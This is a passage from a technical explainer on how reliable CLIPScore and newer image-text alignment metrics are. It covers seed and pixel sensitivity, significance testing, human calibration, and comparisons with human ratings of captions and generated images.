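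Encoders differ in how tightly they pack their embeddings. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by the length of the average embedding, which is close to 0 when embeddings point in all directions and 1 when they all point the same way. For images from a COCO question-answering dataset, the length ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 across four encoders. The type of image mattered even more. With CLIP, the length was 0.69 for the COCO images and 0.97 for chest X-rays. Squaring these lengths gives the approximate average cosine between two images, which is 0.48 for the COCO images and 0.94 for the X-rays. These figures compare images with images, so they don't give the range of image-text scores, but they suggest that a difference of 0.02 may not mean the same thing for X-rays as for everyday photographs.

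### Changes from seeds and pixels

Comparing generators on the same prompts still leaves random variation. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, generated images from 1,000 COCO prompts with four image generators released between 2022 and 2024. They repeated this with three random seeds, the numbers that set the starting noise. They scored the images with CLIPScore and with VQAScore, the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Both scores are multiplied by 100:

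| Generator | CLIPScore, seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 | VQAScore, seed 42 | Seed 3407 | Seed 5096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.39 | 26.34 | 26.36 | 91.18 | 90.90 | 91.06 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25.93 | 25.81 | 25.85 | 86.63 | 86.01 | 85.77 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 25.78 | 25.71 | 25.75 | 87.04 | 87.16 | 86.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.76 | 25.58 | 25.76 | 76.26 | 75.79 | 77.32 |

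With seed 42, the best and worst generators were only 0.63 points apart on CLIPScore, compared with 14.92 on VQAScore. The narrow range matters because CLIPScore varied more between seeds relative to that range. Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIPScore varied by 0.18 between seeds, more than a quarter of the gap between best and worst. Its VQAScore varied by 1.53, about a tenth of the VQAScore gap.

CLIPScore ranked PixArt-Sigma above Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two of the three seeds and below it with the other. DSGScore, which splits the prompt into separate questions about the image, also changed its ranking with the seed. VQAScore gave the same ranking with all three seeds.

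Zhang and Wan argue that small margins don't fully explain the CLIPScore reversal. With seed 3407, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.13 and trailed Stable Diffusion XL by only 0.10, yet it was the ranking against Stable Diffusion 1.5 that changed. Averaged over the three seeds, however, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion 1.5 by only 0.05 and trailed Stable Diffusion XL by 0.12. The pair that swapped places was therefore the closest pair, as one would expect from random variation. A stable ranking can also be wrong, and Zhang and Wan don't assume that VQAScore's is correct.

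They also tested how much an invisible change to an image affects the scores. They raised every pixel value in the Stable Diffusion 3 images from seed 42 by one level on the 0 to 255 scale, leaving values already at 255 as they were. CLIPScore changed by 0.74 points on average, more than the 0.63-point gap between the best and worst generators, and by as much as 7.30. VQAScore changed by 0.44 on average and by as much as 10.36, and DSGScore changed by 3.09 on average and by as much as 50. A half-point difference in CLIPScore between two images for the same prompt is therefore no larger than an invisible change can produce.

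The 0.74 is the average size of the changes, regardless of direction. Rises and falls partly cancel in the generator's mean score, so the mean changes less. If the changes were independent and followed a bell curve centered on zero, the mean over 1,000 prompts would typically move by only about 0.03. Zhang and Wan report only the sizes, so it isn't known whether the pixel change pushes scores more in one direction. An evaluator can find out by scoring both versions of every image and averaging the signed differences.

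### Statistical significance and win share

When one generator's average score is higher than another's, Zhang and Wan use a paired t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They also measure the share of prompts on which the first generator scores higher, which they call the dominance ratio, or win share.

Both start with the differences between the generators' scores on each prompt. Let dᵢ be generator A's score on prompt i minus generator B's. For N prompts, where d̄ is the average difference and σ is the standard deviation of the differences (how much they vary),

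t = d̄ / (σ / √N)

With 1,000 prompts, t above about 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the generators had the same true average, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The win share is simpler:

win share of A = (number of prompts with dᵢ > 0) / N

Suppose A is ahead by 0.15 on average and the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is 2. With 1,000 prompts, t is 2.4, so the lead is statistically significant. But if the differences follow a bell curve, A wins on only about 53% of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, t would rise to 7.5, but A would still win on about 53%.

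Zhang and Wan found large mismatches between models' average scores and the share of prompts they won. With CLIPScore, Stable Diffusion XL's average lead of 0.15 over PixArt-Sigma was statistically significant. With VQAScore, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion XL significantly in one run, 87.16 to 86.01, but won on 49% of prompts and lost on 50%, so its wins must have been larger on average than its losses. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged about 4.5 points more than Stable Diffusion XL but won on only 60% of prompts.

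With 1,000 prompts, a win share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% against 50% is effectively a tie, while 60% against 40% is not. Ties on individual prompts need a stated rule, such as counting half a win for each generator. A win share weights a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 5, and the output that scores higher on the metric may not be the one people prefer.

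A t-test on one seed can't detect an effect the seed has on all the prompts at once, for example if every image starts from the same noise. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several seeds and report the average gap, its spread between seeds, the p-value and the win share.

### Linking raw scores to human matching

None of these statistics shows what a raw cosine of 0.25 means to a person. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked this out for one encoder and one kind of image in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language models*. To study how often young children see what the people around them are talking about, they used 325 hours of recorded speech, with video from cameras worn by 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. A speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored each sentence against the video frames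 recorded as it was spoken.

To check the scores, the researchers sampled 732 pairs of a frame and a sentence across the range of scores and across different activities and rooms. They recruited 80 people, some of whom saw a sentence and chose the matching frame from four. The others saw a frame and chose the matching sentence from four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers had first asked people to rate each match from 1 to 5, but people's ideas of "alignment" seemed too vague for consistent ratings.

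People chose correctly more often as the CLIP score rose. Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a slope of 18.5, which puts accuracy at 50% for a cosine of 0.25, about 72% for 0.30, and about 28%, close to guessing, for 0.20. The 50% point stayed between 0.24 and 0.26 in each of the eight most common activities, such as reading and eating. Earlier researchers had used a similar threshold, 0.24, for a strong match. By that threshold, an average of about 13% of adults' sentences strongly matched what the child was seeing.

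CLIP's accuracy on the same task rose much more steeply, from almost 0% at low scores to almost 100% at high ones, and also passed 50% between 0.24 and 0.26. People were right about a quarter of the time on pairs that CLIP almost always got wrong, which suggests that CLIP gives some genuine matches too low a score.

The 0.25 is specific to this setting. The wrong options were random frames or sentences from the same sample, and more similar options would have made the task harder. A frame and sentence counted as a match if they occurred together, whether or not the sentence described the frame. For example, "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen with no fork in view. The speech recogniser also made many errors, and CLIP's central crop removed some book text that adults were reading aloud.

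To calibrate scores for generated images, an evaluator could sample image-prompt pairs across the full range of scores, have people match them in the same way, and fit a new curve for the encoder and type of prompt being used. The wrong options should resemble the errors the evaluation is meant to catch. If they are all unrelated pictures, the curve will show only how well a score predicts whether people can recognise the general subject.

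## Checking caption scores against human ratings

CLIPScore began as a way to evaluate captions without the human-written references that older metrics need. BLEU-4 counts the runs of up to four words that a caption shares with its references. METEOR also matches synonyms, CIDEr gives rarer words more weight, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that a parser finds in each text. All four can penalise a good caption for unusual wording. Hessel and colleagues tested whether a score computed from only the image and the caption agrees better with human ratings.

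### Short captions of photographs

"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" uses several existing collections of human judgements. In Flickr8K-Expert, people gave 17,000 ratings to 5,664 image-caption pairs, from 1 for a caption unrelated to the image to 4 for a caption without errors. Flickr8K-CF has 145,000 yes-or-no judgements, and Composite has 12,000 ratings of captions for photographs from COCO and Flickr. Pascal-50S has 4,000 pairs of captions, with 48 people choosing the better caption in each pair.

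Hessel and colleagues also used FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which researchers had replaced one noun phrase with a plausible but wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". A metric passes if it gives the original caption the higher score.

The first three columns below show Kendall's correlation multiplied by 100, and the others show the percentage of pairs that the metric ordered correctly.

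| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite | Pascal-50S | FOIL, 1 reference | FOIL, 4 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| METEOR | 41.8 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 85.4 |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 90.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
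| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 91.0 | 92.6 |

CLIPScore correlated better with the ratings than the four older metrics did, even though those metrics had four or five references per image. Figures from different papers are harder to compare because they depend on how the ratings are counted. Hessel and colleagues counted the three ratings of each Flickr8K-Expert pair as separate data points. When they averaged the three ratings first, SPICE's score rose from 44.9 to 52.9, above the 51.2 the table lists for CLIPScore.

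On Pascal-50S, CLIPScore beats METEOR by only 80.7% to 80.1%. The original paper reported a larger lead, 83.7% to 78.2%, using a file with 11 judgements per pair. After another researcher reported a discrepancy in 2022, Hessel and colleagues switched to the standard 48 judgements, which gave the current figures. The test favours metrics that use references, because the raters compared the two captions with a reference and never saw the image.

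The Pascal-50S average also combines easy and hard comparisons. When one of two human-written captions didn't belong to the image, CLIPScore picked the right one 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it picked the one that people preferred only 56.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% for METEOR and 50% for guessing.

On FOIL, CLIPScore scored 87.2%, not far below the roughly 92% that people scored on a similar task. CIDEr did better than CLIPScore when it had four references. FOIL only swaps nouns, and contrastive training should make that kind of error the easiest to detect.

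CLIP might have seen many of these photographs during training, so Hessel and colleagues collected 250 personal photographs that had never been online. A commercial Microsoft service and an older research model each captioned every photograph, and three of the researchers chose the more accurate caption. CLIPScore matched the majority choice 86% of the time, and the human agreement rate was 93%. This makes it unlikely that the score works only on memorised images. But always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the majority 72% of the time, and the raters preferred the Microsoft caption 81% of the time, so the test mostly measured whether CLIPScore could tell a strong captioner from a weak one.

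Hessel and colleagues also compared the average scores of 12 captioning systems with human evaluations and found Spearman correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. They warn against relying on this test because, with so few systems, a metric that assigns random scores can correlate well with human evaluations if someone runs it several times and keeps the best result. For literal descriptions, they recommend reporting both a metric that uses the image and one that uses only reference captions, such as SPICE, because each explains some variation in human ratings that the other misses.

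### Captions that the image cannot confirm

CLIPScore did badly on two kinds of caption in the same paper. The first is news captions. People had compared two models' captions for each of 106 images from *New York Times* articles and chosen the one closer to the published caption. METEOR matched their choices 93% of the time, BLEU-4 91% and CLIPScore 65%.

For a picture of a room, CLIPScore was higher for "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The published caption explained that the room was part of a tour by that organisation. Nothing in the picture shows this, so no score based only on the image could have identified their choice. METEOR and BLEU-4 use the published caption, which the raters also saw. CLIPScore did better when the picture contained evidence, for example when it matched a black-and-white photograph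 to 1933 instead of 1977.

The second kind is captions written to be engaging. Researchers asked people to comment on images in a given personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic, and other people compared these comments with ordinary descriptions. Across 2,400 comparisons, people found the personality caption more engaging 65% of the time, while CLIPScore gave the plain description the higher score 80% of the time. A plain description names what the image shows, but a joke or a feeling about the image adds words that nothing in it supports. The human ratings and CLIPScore also measure different things, since a caption can be engaging without being a good description.

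When both captions were written to be engaging, CLIPScore agreed with people 57% of the time, the same as a rule based only on length. Reference-based metrics agreed with people 51% to 53% of the time.

CLIPScore did much better on alt text, the descriptions that Twitter users can attach to images for blind and low-vision readers. Its Kendall correlation with 2,800 quality ratings was 0.484, compared with 0.25 for caption length alone. The older approach lacked useful references here, because the only ones were the tweets themselves. The raters were sighted experts, so the result doesn't show how useful blind readers would find the descriptions.

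### Completeness and accuracy

A single rating doesn't show whether a caption lost marks for being wrong or for leaving something out. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi et al., 2021) rated captions from 1 to 5 separately for precision (whether what the caption says is true) and recall (how much of the important content it covers). The study used 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and four machine captions. For example, one photograph shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray creates a rainbow. The caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" got 5 for precision but 3 for recall because it leaves out the rainbow.

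CLIPScore's Pearson correlation was 0.28 with recall and 0.17 with precision. The older metrics had the opposite pattern. CIDEr's correlation, for instance, was 0.11 with recall and 0.21 with precision. Kasai and colleagues also tested a version of RefCLIPScore that compares the caption only with the references, and its correlation was 0.11 with recall and 0.37 with precision. Image embeddings therefore help detect missing content that the references may also omit, while references are better for catching false statements. RefCLIPScore combines the two and had the highest correlation with the overall mark, 0.41 against 0.32 for CLIPScore.

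The weak result for precision is consistent with the FOIL results, because many of the precision errors in this study were subtler than a swapped noun. A caption lost one mark for calling a red suitcase pink, and two marks for placing a cat in the suitcase instead of on it. Precision marks were also mostly high, which left less variation to predict, although the reference-only version predicted the same marks much better.

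CLIPScore also barely distinguished human captions from machine captions. The human captions had an average overall mark of 4.56, against 4.25 for the best model's captions, but the average CLIPScores were 0.791 for the human captions and 0.784 for the model's. The human captions' CIDEr score was well below the model's, at 111.5 against 141.8. As captions improve, more comparisons are between two good captions, where CLIPScore was already weakest on Pascal-50S.

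### Successors to CLIPScore

PAC-S uses CLIPScore's formula with a scaling factor of 2 instead of 2.5 and fine-tuned encoders. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) retrained the last projection layer of each CLIP encoder on COCO. BLIP wrote an extra caption for each real image, and Stable Diffusion generated an extra image for each real caption. The contrastive loss treated these as additional correct matches, with a small weight.

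With the same ViT-B/32 encoder, PAC-S scored 54.3 on Flickr8K-Expert against CLIPScore's 51.2, and 55.7 against 53.8 on Composite. Its accuracy on FOIL was 89.9%, against 87.2% for CLIPScore. Sarto and colleagues found gains of similar size from using a larger encoder without fine-tuning. Plain CLIPScore with OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 scored 54.5 on Flickr8K-Expert and 92.2% on FOIL, and PAC-S with that encoder scored only 1.2 and 0.9 points higher. On COCO, PAC-S did not separate human captions, which averaged 0.818, from the best model's, which averaged 0.821.

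*VCRScore* (Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma, 2024) trained a regression model to predict human ratings. Its inputs are a CLIP score, a score from another image-text model, ViLT, and the overlap between the caption's words and those in the reference captions and the names of objects that two detectors find in the image. VCRScore therefore needs reference captions. Four people rated 600 captions of 100 COCO images twice, three months apart. On the 360 captions held out for testing, VCRScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.649 with the average rating, against 0.506 for CLIPScore. On held-out pairs from older datasets, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.652.

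Most of this improvement doesn't come from the regression, since a CLIP model fine-tuned for image search and combined with references reached 0.620 and 0.716 without any training on ratings. CLIPScore may also have been at a disadvantage. Ruiz and colleagues removed 21,974 of the 81,289 older pairs because they had a rating of zero, and CLIPScore is best at detecting completely wrong captions. In their own dataset, captions from the Meshed-Memory Transformer had an average CLIPScore of only 0.39, while Sarto and colleagues reported 0.605 for the same model on COCO. If a processing error caused the 0.39, the 0.506 is too low as well.

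### Turning the caption back into an image

The round-trip method generates an image from the caption and compares it with the original. An accurate caption should contain enough information to produce a similar image. In *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave captions to DALL-E 3 through GPT-4, embedded the original and generated images with a ViT-g/14 encoder, and computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings. The method needs no reference captions, and a person can look at the generated image to see what the caption conveyed.

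On Huang and colleagues' own dataset, the average cosine similarity was about 0.67 for correct captions and 0.47 for incorrect ones. This is a weak test because the incorrect captions in their examples describe entirely different scenes, such as a boy playing baseball for a photograph of two women holding a cake, and CLIPScore already handles such cases almost perfectly. They call the experiment a human evaluation because people wrote the correct captions, but they don't report a correlation with graded ratings.

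The method also adds a source of error, since the generator can produce the wrong image from a correct caption, and it has to fill in whatever the caption leaves out. "A dog on a beach" may be accurate, but the generated image will probably show a different breed, pose and background. A low cosine similarity could therefore mean that the caption is wrong, that it lacks detail, or that the generator failed.

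### Long captions from multimodal models

The captions in the early datasets are about one sentence long. Multimodal language models now write whole paragraphs, and in most of the recent tests against human ratings, CLIPScore loses its advantage on these longer captions.

The largest difference appears in CapArena, a platform on which people compare detailed captions of the same image without knowing who wrote them. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected 6,522 votes on captions by 14 models and by people, and then checked how often various metrics agreed with the votes. They also replaced the votes with each metric's choices, recalculated the ranking of the models, and compared it with the human ranking:

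| Method | Agreement with votes | Spearman correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | not applicable |
| GPT-4o as judge, without references | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | −0.226 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |

Random guessing would not score 50% here, because people could also declare a tie, and Cheng and colleagues set each metric's threshold so that it produced ties about as often as people did. If the share of ties is p and the metric otherwise guesses, its expected agreement is

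p² + (1 − p)² / 2

This is at least one third for every p, so CLIPScore's 32.5% is no better than guessing. Its mistakes are not random, either. Agreement was only 26.6% on captions from models far apart in the human ranking, which should be the easiest to judge, and 35.5% on captions from models close together. The negative correlation means that models people ranked high tended to rank low by CLIPScore.

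*SPECS* (2025) compares metrics on a smaller set of human ratings, covering 100 images with five model-written captions each. CLIPScore's Kendall correlation with the ratings was 0.17, compared with 0.27 for BLEU-4 and 0.11 for PAC-S. On Flickr8K-Expert, CLIPScore's correlation had been much higher than BLEU-4's.

LongCLIP raises CLIP's token limit from 77 to 248, but it reached only 0.18 in the same test and ranked the CapArena models in roughly the wrong order. Besides accepting longer captions, the encoder must respond correctly to each added detail. *SPECS* tests this by adding details to captions one at a time. CLIP's cosine rose for 62.6% of the correct additions and fell for 68.3% of the wrong ones, where guessing would give 50%.

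The *SPECS* metric uses a version of LongCLIP fine-tuned so that the cosine rises when a caption gains a correct detail, such as when "a blanket" becomes "a blanket with fringed edges", and falls when the caption gains a detail from another image's caption. The fine-tuning raised the two percentages to 95.4% and 90.4%, and the correlation with human ratings to 0.41. FLEUR, a metric based on a multimodal language model, reached 0.42 but needs roughly 260 times as much computation. The best metric in the comparison, DCScore, uses GPT-4o to check captions fact by fact and reached 0.53.

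The fine-tuned encoder is less useful for other tasks. Its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell to 11%, from 68% for CLIP. The wrong details in its training came from unrelated images and usually had their words shuffled, which made them easy to spot. The high percentages therefore don't show that it would catch a plausible mistake. *SPECS* recommends keeping CLIP for captions under 60 tokens, where CLIPScore still agreed reasonably well with human ratings, and using the new encoder for longer ones.

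*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, is more favourable. It found that CLIPScore and PAC-S++, a later version of PAC-S, remained reliable for comparing systems that write longer captions, while metrics based on word overlap did worse because the COCO references are short. However, the survey compares systems by their average scores, and CapArena found that these averages can rank systems in the wrong order. The two may disagree partly because their captions differ in length, since a caption can be much longer than COCO's and still fit within CLIP's limit. For paragraph-length captions, CapArena's direct comparison with thousands of human votes is the stronger evidence.

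Larger collections of ratings now make it easier to test new metrics. *VELA* (2025) introduced LongCap-Arena, which contains 32,246 human judgements of long captions that ten models wrote for 7,805 images. *CapProbe* (2026) points out that judge models' scores vary between runs, and that GPT-style models often wrote the reference captions the judges use, which makes the evaluation circular. It favours having a language model answer questions from the caption, because the answers can be checked.

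### An 18% gain from rewriting captions

Researchers still use CLIP scores as evidence that machine-written captions are better than the originals. In *S1-MMAlign*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 15.5 million figures from 2.5 million scientific papers and had Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, rewrite the captions. The model received each figure with the paper's title and abstract and the text that cites the figure. The mean CLIP score rose by 18.21%, and the variance fell by about 28%.

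The gain shows that CLIP places the new texts closer to the figures, plausibly because many original captions barely describe what is visible. One reads "Validation of the iSNP method" and then mentions the patient data, while the rewritten version describes a flowchart in one panel and a bar chart in another. As with news captions, text that names what the image shows scores higher, even if the original caption was correct and more useful to a reader who had the paper.

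The gain doesn't show that the new statements are true. A caption can identify a bar chart but describe its bars incorrectly. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may have invented details, especially in specialised fields. Text taken from an abstract may also include claims that readers can't check against the figure.

Length is also a problem. The average caption grew from 267 to 759 characters, and 759 characters is roughly 150 to 190 tokens at four or five characters per token. Wang and colleagues don't name the encoder they used for scoring or explain how they handled long texts. If they used a standard CLIP model that truncates long text, the scores reflect less than half of a typical new caption.

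Some of the gain could come from style alone, because certain texts score higher than others with nearly every image. One way to check is to score each new caption against a figure from a different paper. If these mismatched scores rise as much as the matched ones, the rewriting has not made the captions fit their own figures better.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained the same models on a million figures, once with the original captions and once with the rewritten ones. With the new captions, the accuracy of one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, rose from 39.7% to 51.9% on questions about charts and from 51.4% to 58.0% on questions about documents. On two other tests, covering scientific figures and medical images, the gain was less than one point. The new captions are therefore better training material for some tasks, but many could still contain errors,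 because a model can learn from captions that are useful on average. To find out how many do, experts in the field would have to check a sample against the figures.

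## Checking image scores against human ratings

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore only on captions. Anyone who uses it on generated images needs separate evidence, because an image can contain every object named in its prompt but with the wrong colours, number or positions. Since 2024, several groups have compared scores with human ratings of generated images. Their results differ widely, partly because some tests compare images for the same prompt and others mix images for different prompts.

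### Ratings across many prompts

*Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers. About half the prompts involve only objects, scenes, attributes and relations. The rest add counting, comparison or logic, as in "three white seagulls flying over a blue lake". The images came from six generators released in 2022 and 2023: Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, SDXL Turbo, DeepFloyd-IF, Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3.

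Three people rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 (no match) to 5 (exact match). Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. DALL-E 3, the best generator, averaged 4.3 on the simpler prompts and 3.4 on the harder ones.

The table gives the results, multiplied by 100, for five of the automatic scores. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices between images. DSG and VQAScore are the question-answering scores that Zhang and Wan also tested.

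| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.9 | 19.3 | 13.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 55.1 | 25.0 | 20.7 |
| DSG | 54.2 | 32.5 | 23.1 |
| PickScore | 57.7 | 36.6 | 25.9 |
| VQAScore | 63.1 | 46.0 | 37.1 |

Squaring Pearson's correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the score explains. That share is about 4% for CLIPScore, 6% for BLIP-2 and 21% for VQAScore.

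BLIP-2's small lead over CLIPScore is not reliable. It shrank from 5.7 points in the earlier version to 0.8 in the full paper, *GenAI-Bench* (2024), which reports Pearson correlations of 16.4 for CLIPScore, 17.2 for BLIP-2 and 49.9 for VQAScore. VQAScore's lead is much larger and held up in both versions. However, the same research group had introduced VQAScore in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) and tested it there on 527 of the GenAI-Bench prompts, so tests by other groups matter more.

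### What a pairwise accuracy of 51.9% means

CLIPScore's 51.9% looks like a coin toss, but guessing doesn't score 50% on this test. Li and colleagues used a version of pairwise accuracy from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, who developed it for machine translation. This version gives a score credit for predicting ties in the human ratings:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order in both + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

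Deutsch and colleagues give the example of six items that people rated 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets only the last pair wrong, so its accuracy is 14 out of 15, or 93%. A metric that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly orders every pair that people rated differently, but it gives different scores to the four items that people rated equally. It gets the six pairs among those items wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. Kendall's tau-b correlation is nearly the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77.

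Cosine similarity almost never gives two images exactly the same score, so it would get nearly every pair that human raters scored as tied wrong. Tie calibration, also from Deutsch and colleagues, treats score differences below a threshold as ties and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

The accuracy of guessing depends on how often people's ratings tie. If a share t of the pairs are tied, an uninformative score is right on (1 − t)/2 of all pairs if it never predicts a tie, and on t of them if it always does. Since calibration picks the better option, guessing would be right 33% of the time if a third of the pairs were tied, 45% if a tenth were, and 50% if half were.

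The published results make it possible to estimate t. If the automatic scores have almost no ties of their own, and Kendall's value τ is tau-b, then

accuracy ≈ [(1 − t) + τ√(1 − t)] / 2

Setting t = 0.09 gives 51.9% for CLIPScore and 63.2% for VQAScore, very close to the published 51.9% and 63.1%. So about 9% of the pairs were probably tied in the human ratings, and guessing would score about 46%. Among the pairs that people rated differently, CLIPScore put about 57% in the right order, BLIP-2 about 61% and VQAScore about 69%. CLIPScore is therefore only slightly better than chance.

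In nearly all of these pairs, the two images are for different prompts. With 1,600 prompts and six images for each, every image is paired with 5 images for its own prompt and 9,594 for other prompts. The accuracy therefore barely measures whether CLIPScore can pick the better of two images for the same prompt.

### Results by type of content

Kasaei and colleagues tested 12 measures on 2,400 image-prompt pairs from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that already had human ratings. They calculated Spearman correlations separately for eight kinds of prompt, such as those about colour or counting. The images are older than the 2025 paper and come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from four methods from 2022 and 2023 for making such models follow prompts more closely.

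| Kind of prompt | CLIPScore | BLIP-2 | VQAScore | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.250 | 0.678 | 0.772 (DA Score) |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.520 (ImageReward) |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.546 | 0.701 | 0.734 (ImageReward) |
| Position in 2D | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.533 | 0.533 (VQAScore) |
| Position in 3D | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.339 | 0.427 (DSG) |
| Other relations | 0.439 | 0.353 | 0.495 | 0.535 (HPS) |
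| Counting | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.473 | 0.526 (TIFA) |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.235 | 0.638 | 0.638 (VQAScore) |

DA Score, DSG and TIFA use a visual question-answering model to answer questions about the prompt. ImageReward and HPS are preference models trained on human choices between images.

Six measures led in at least one category, and CLIPScore led in none. CLIPScore was furthest behind on colour, where all five question-answering measures had correlations at least 0.3 higher. It was more competitive on 2D position, where it beat every question-answering measure except VQAScore. Its highest correlation was 0.535, on texture, but BLIP-2 and all three preference models also had their highest correlations there, so this is probably not a strength specific to CLIPScore.

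Small differences in the table mean little. If the samples are spread evenly, each category has 300, which gives a correlation of about 0.35 a standard error of roughly 0.05. The gap between BLIP-2 (0.416) and DSG (0.427) for position in 3D is therefore too small to show that BLIP-2 is worse.

Kasaei and colleagues also fitted a linear model for each category that predicted the human ratings from all 12 measures together. CLIPScore's weight was zero in four categories, negative in three and positive only for "other relations", which include actions such as a man holding a guitar. These weights suggest that CLIPScore adds little once the other measures are available. A negative weight doesn't mean that CLIPScore falls as images improve, because the measures overlap and one can offset another in the model.

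Question-answering measures can correlate highly with human ratings and still often fail to distinguish two good images, because many of their scores were close to the maximum. CLIPScore and BLIP-2 had a different problem, as most of their scores were bunched in the middle of the range.

### Ordering images by the number of errors

The strongest evidence in CLIPScore's favour comes from a test without human ratings of quality. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) argue in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that ratings are partly subjective. If a prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, people may disagree about whether a blue shirt is worse than missing fruit, but an image with both errors is clearly worse than an image with only one.

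Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, therefore sorts images by their errors. It has 165 prompts and about 2,800 images, an average of 17 per prompt, mostly from DALL-E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion. For each prompt, the images form a graph that starts with correct images and adds one error at each step. Three annotators checked every graph. The benchmark compares the blue shirt and the missing fruit with the correct images and with the images that have both errors, but not with each other.

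Saxon and colleagues used two main tests:

- **Ordering** is the Spearman correlation between the number of errors and the score along each path through the graph, with the sign set so that higher is better.
- **Separation** measures how well the score distinguishes images at neighbouring steps. For every possible threshold, take the share of each group that scores below it. The separation is the largest difference between the two shares, and it reaches 100% if some threshold splits the groups perfectly.

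The "real errors" columns cover only images that a generator produced from the original prompt and whose mistakes annotators labelled afterwards. In much of the rest of the benchmark, the researchers created errors deliberately, for example by removing the teddy bear from a prompt about a Christmas tree and a teddy bear.

| Measure | Ordering, all | Ordering, real errors | Separation, all | Separation, real errors |
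|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |

DSG with GPT-4V had the best ordering of any measure, and TIFA with InstructBLIP had the best separation of any question-answering measure. CLIPScore came within 8.2 points of DSG on ordering and beat TIFA by 5.7 points on separation, with roughly a million times less computation than the measures that use GPT-4V. Saxon and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are sufficient, or even preferable, for detecting objective errors.

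The ordering result is the more convincing of the two. The ordering measure slightly penalises metrics whose scores rarely tie. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get a perfect rank correlation, while scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get about 0.95, although they are just as correct. CLIPScore therefore orders images a little better than its 71.4 suggests.

Separation has the opposite bias. It ignores direction, so a score that consistently rated the worse images higher would also get 100%. It is also high by chance when groups are small, and the benchmark averages only 3.4 images per error level for each prompt. With two groups of three images, random scores without ties would have an average separation of 57%. Chance raises separation less for scores with many ties, so part of CLIPScore's lead may come from this effect.

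A third test measures how far the average score falls with each added error, relative to the standard deviation of scores across all images and prompts. CLIPScore did worse than DSG with GPT-4V on this test, falling by 89.7% of a standard deviation per error compared with 110.2%. This is the only one of the three tests affected by differences between prompts, which increase the standard deviation.

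### How both findings can hold

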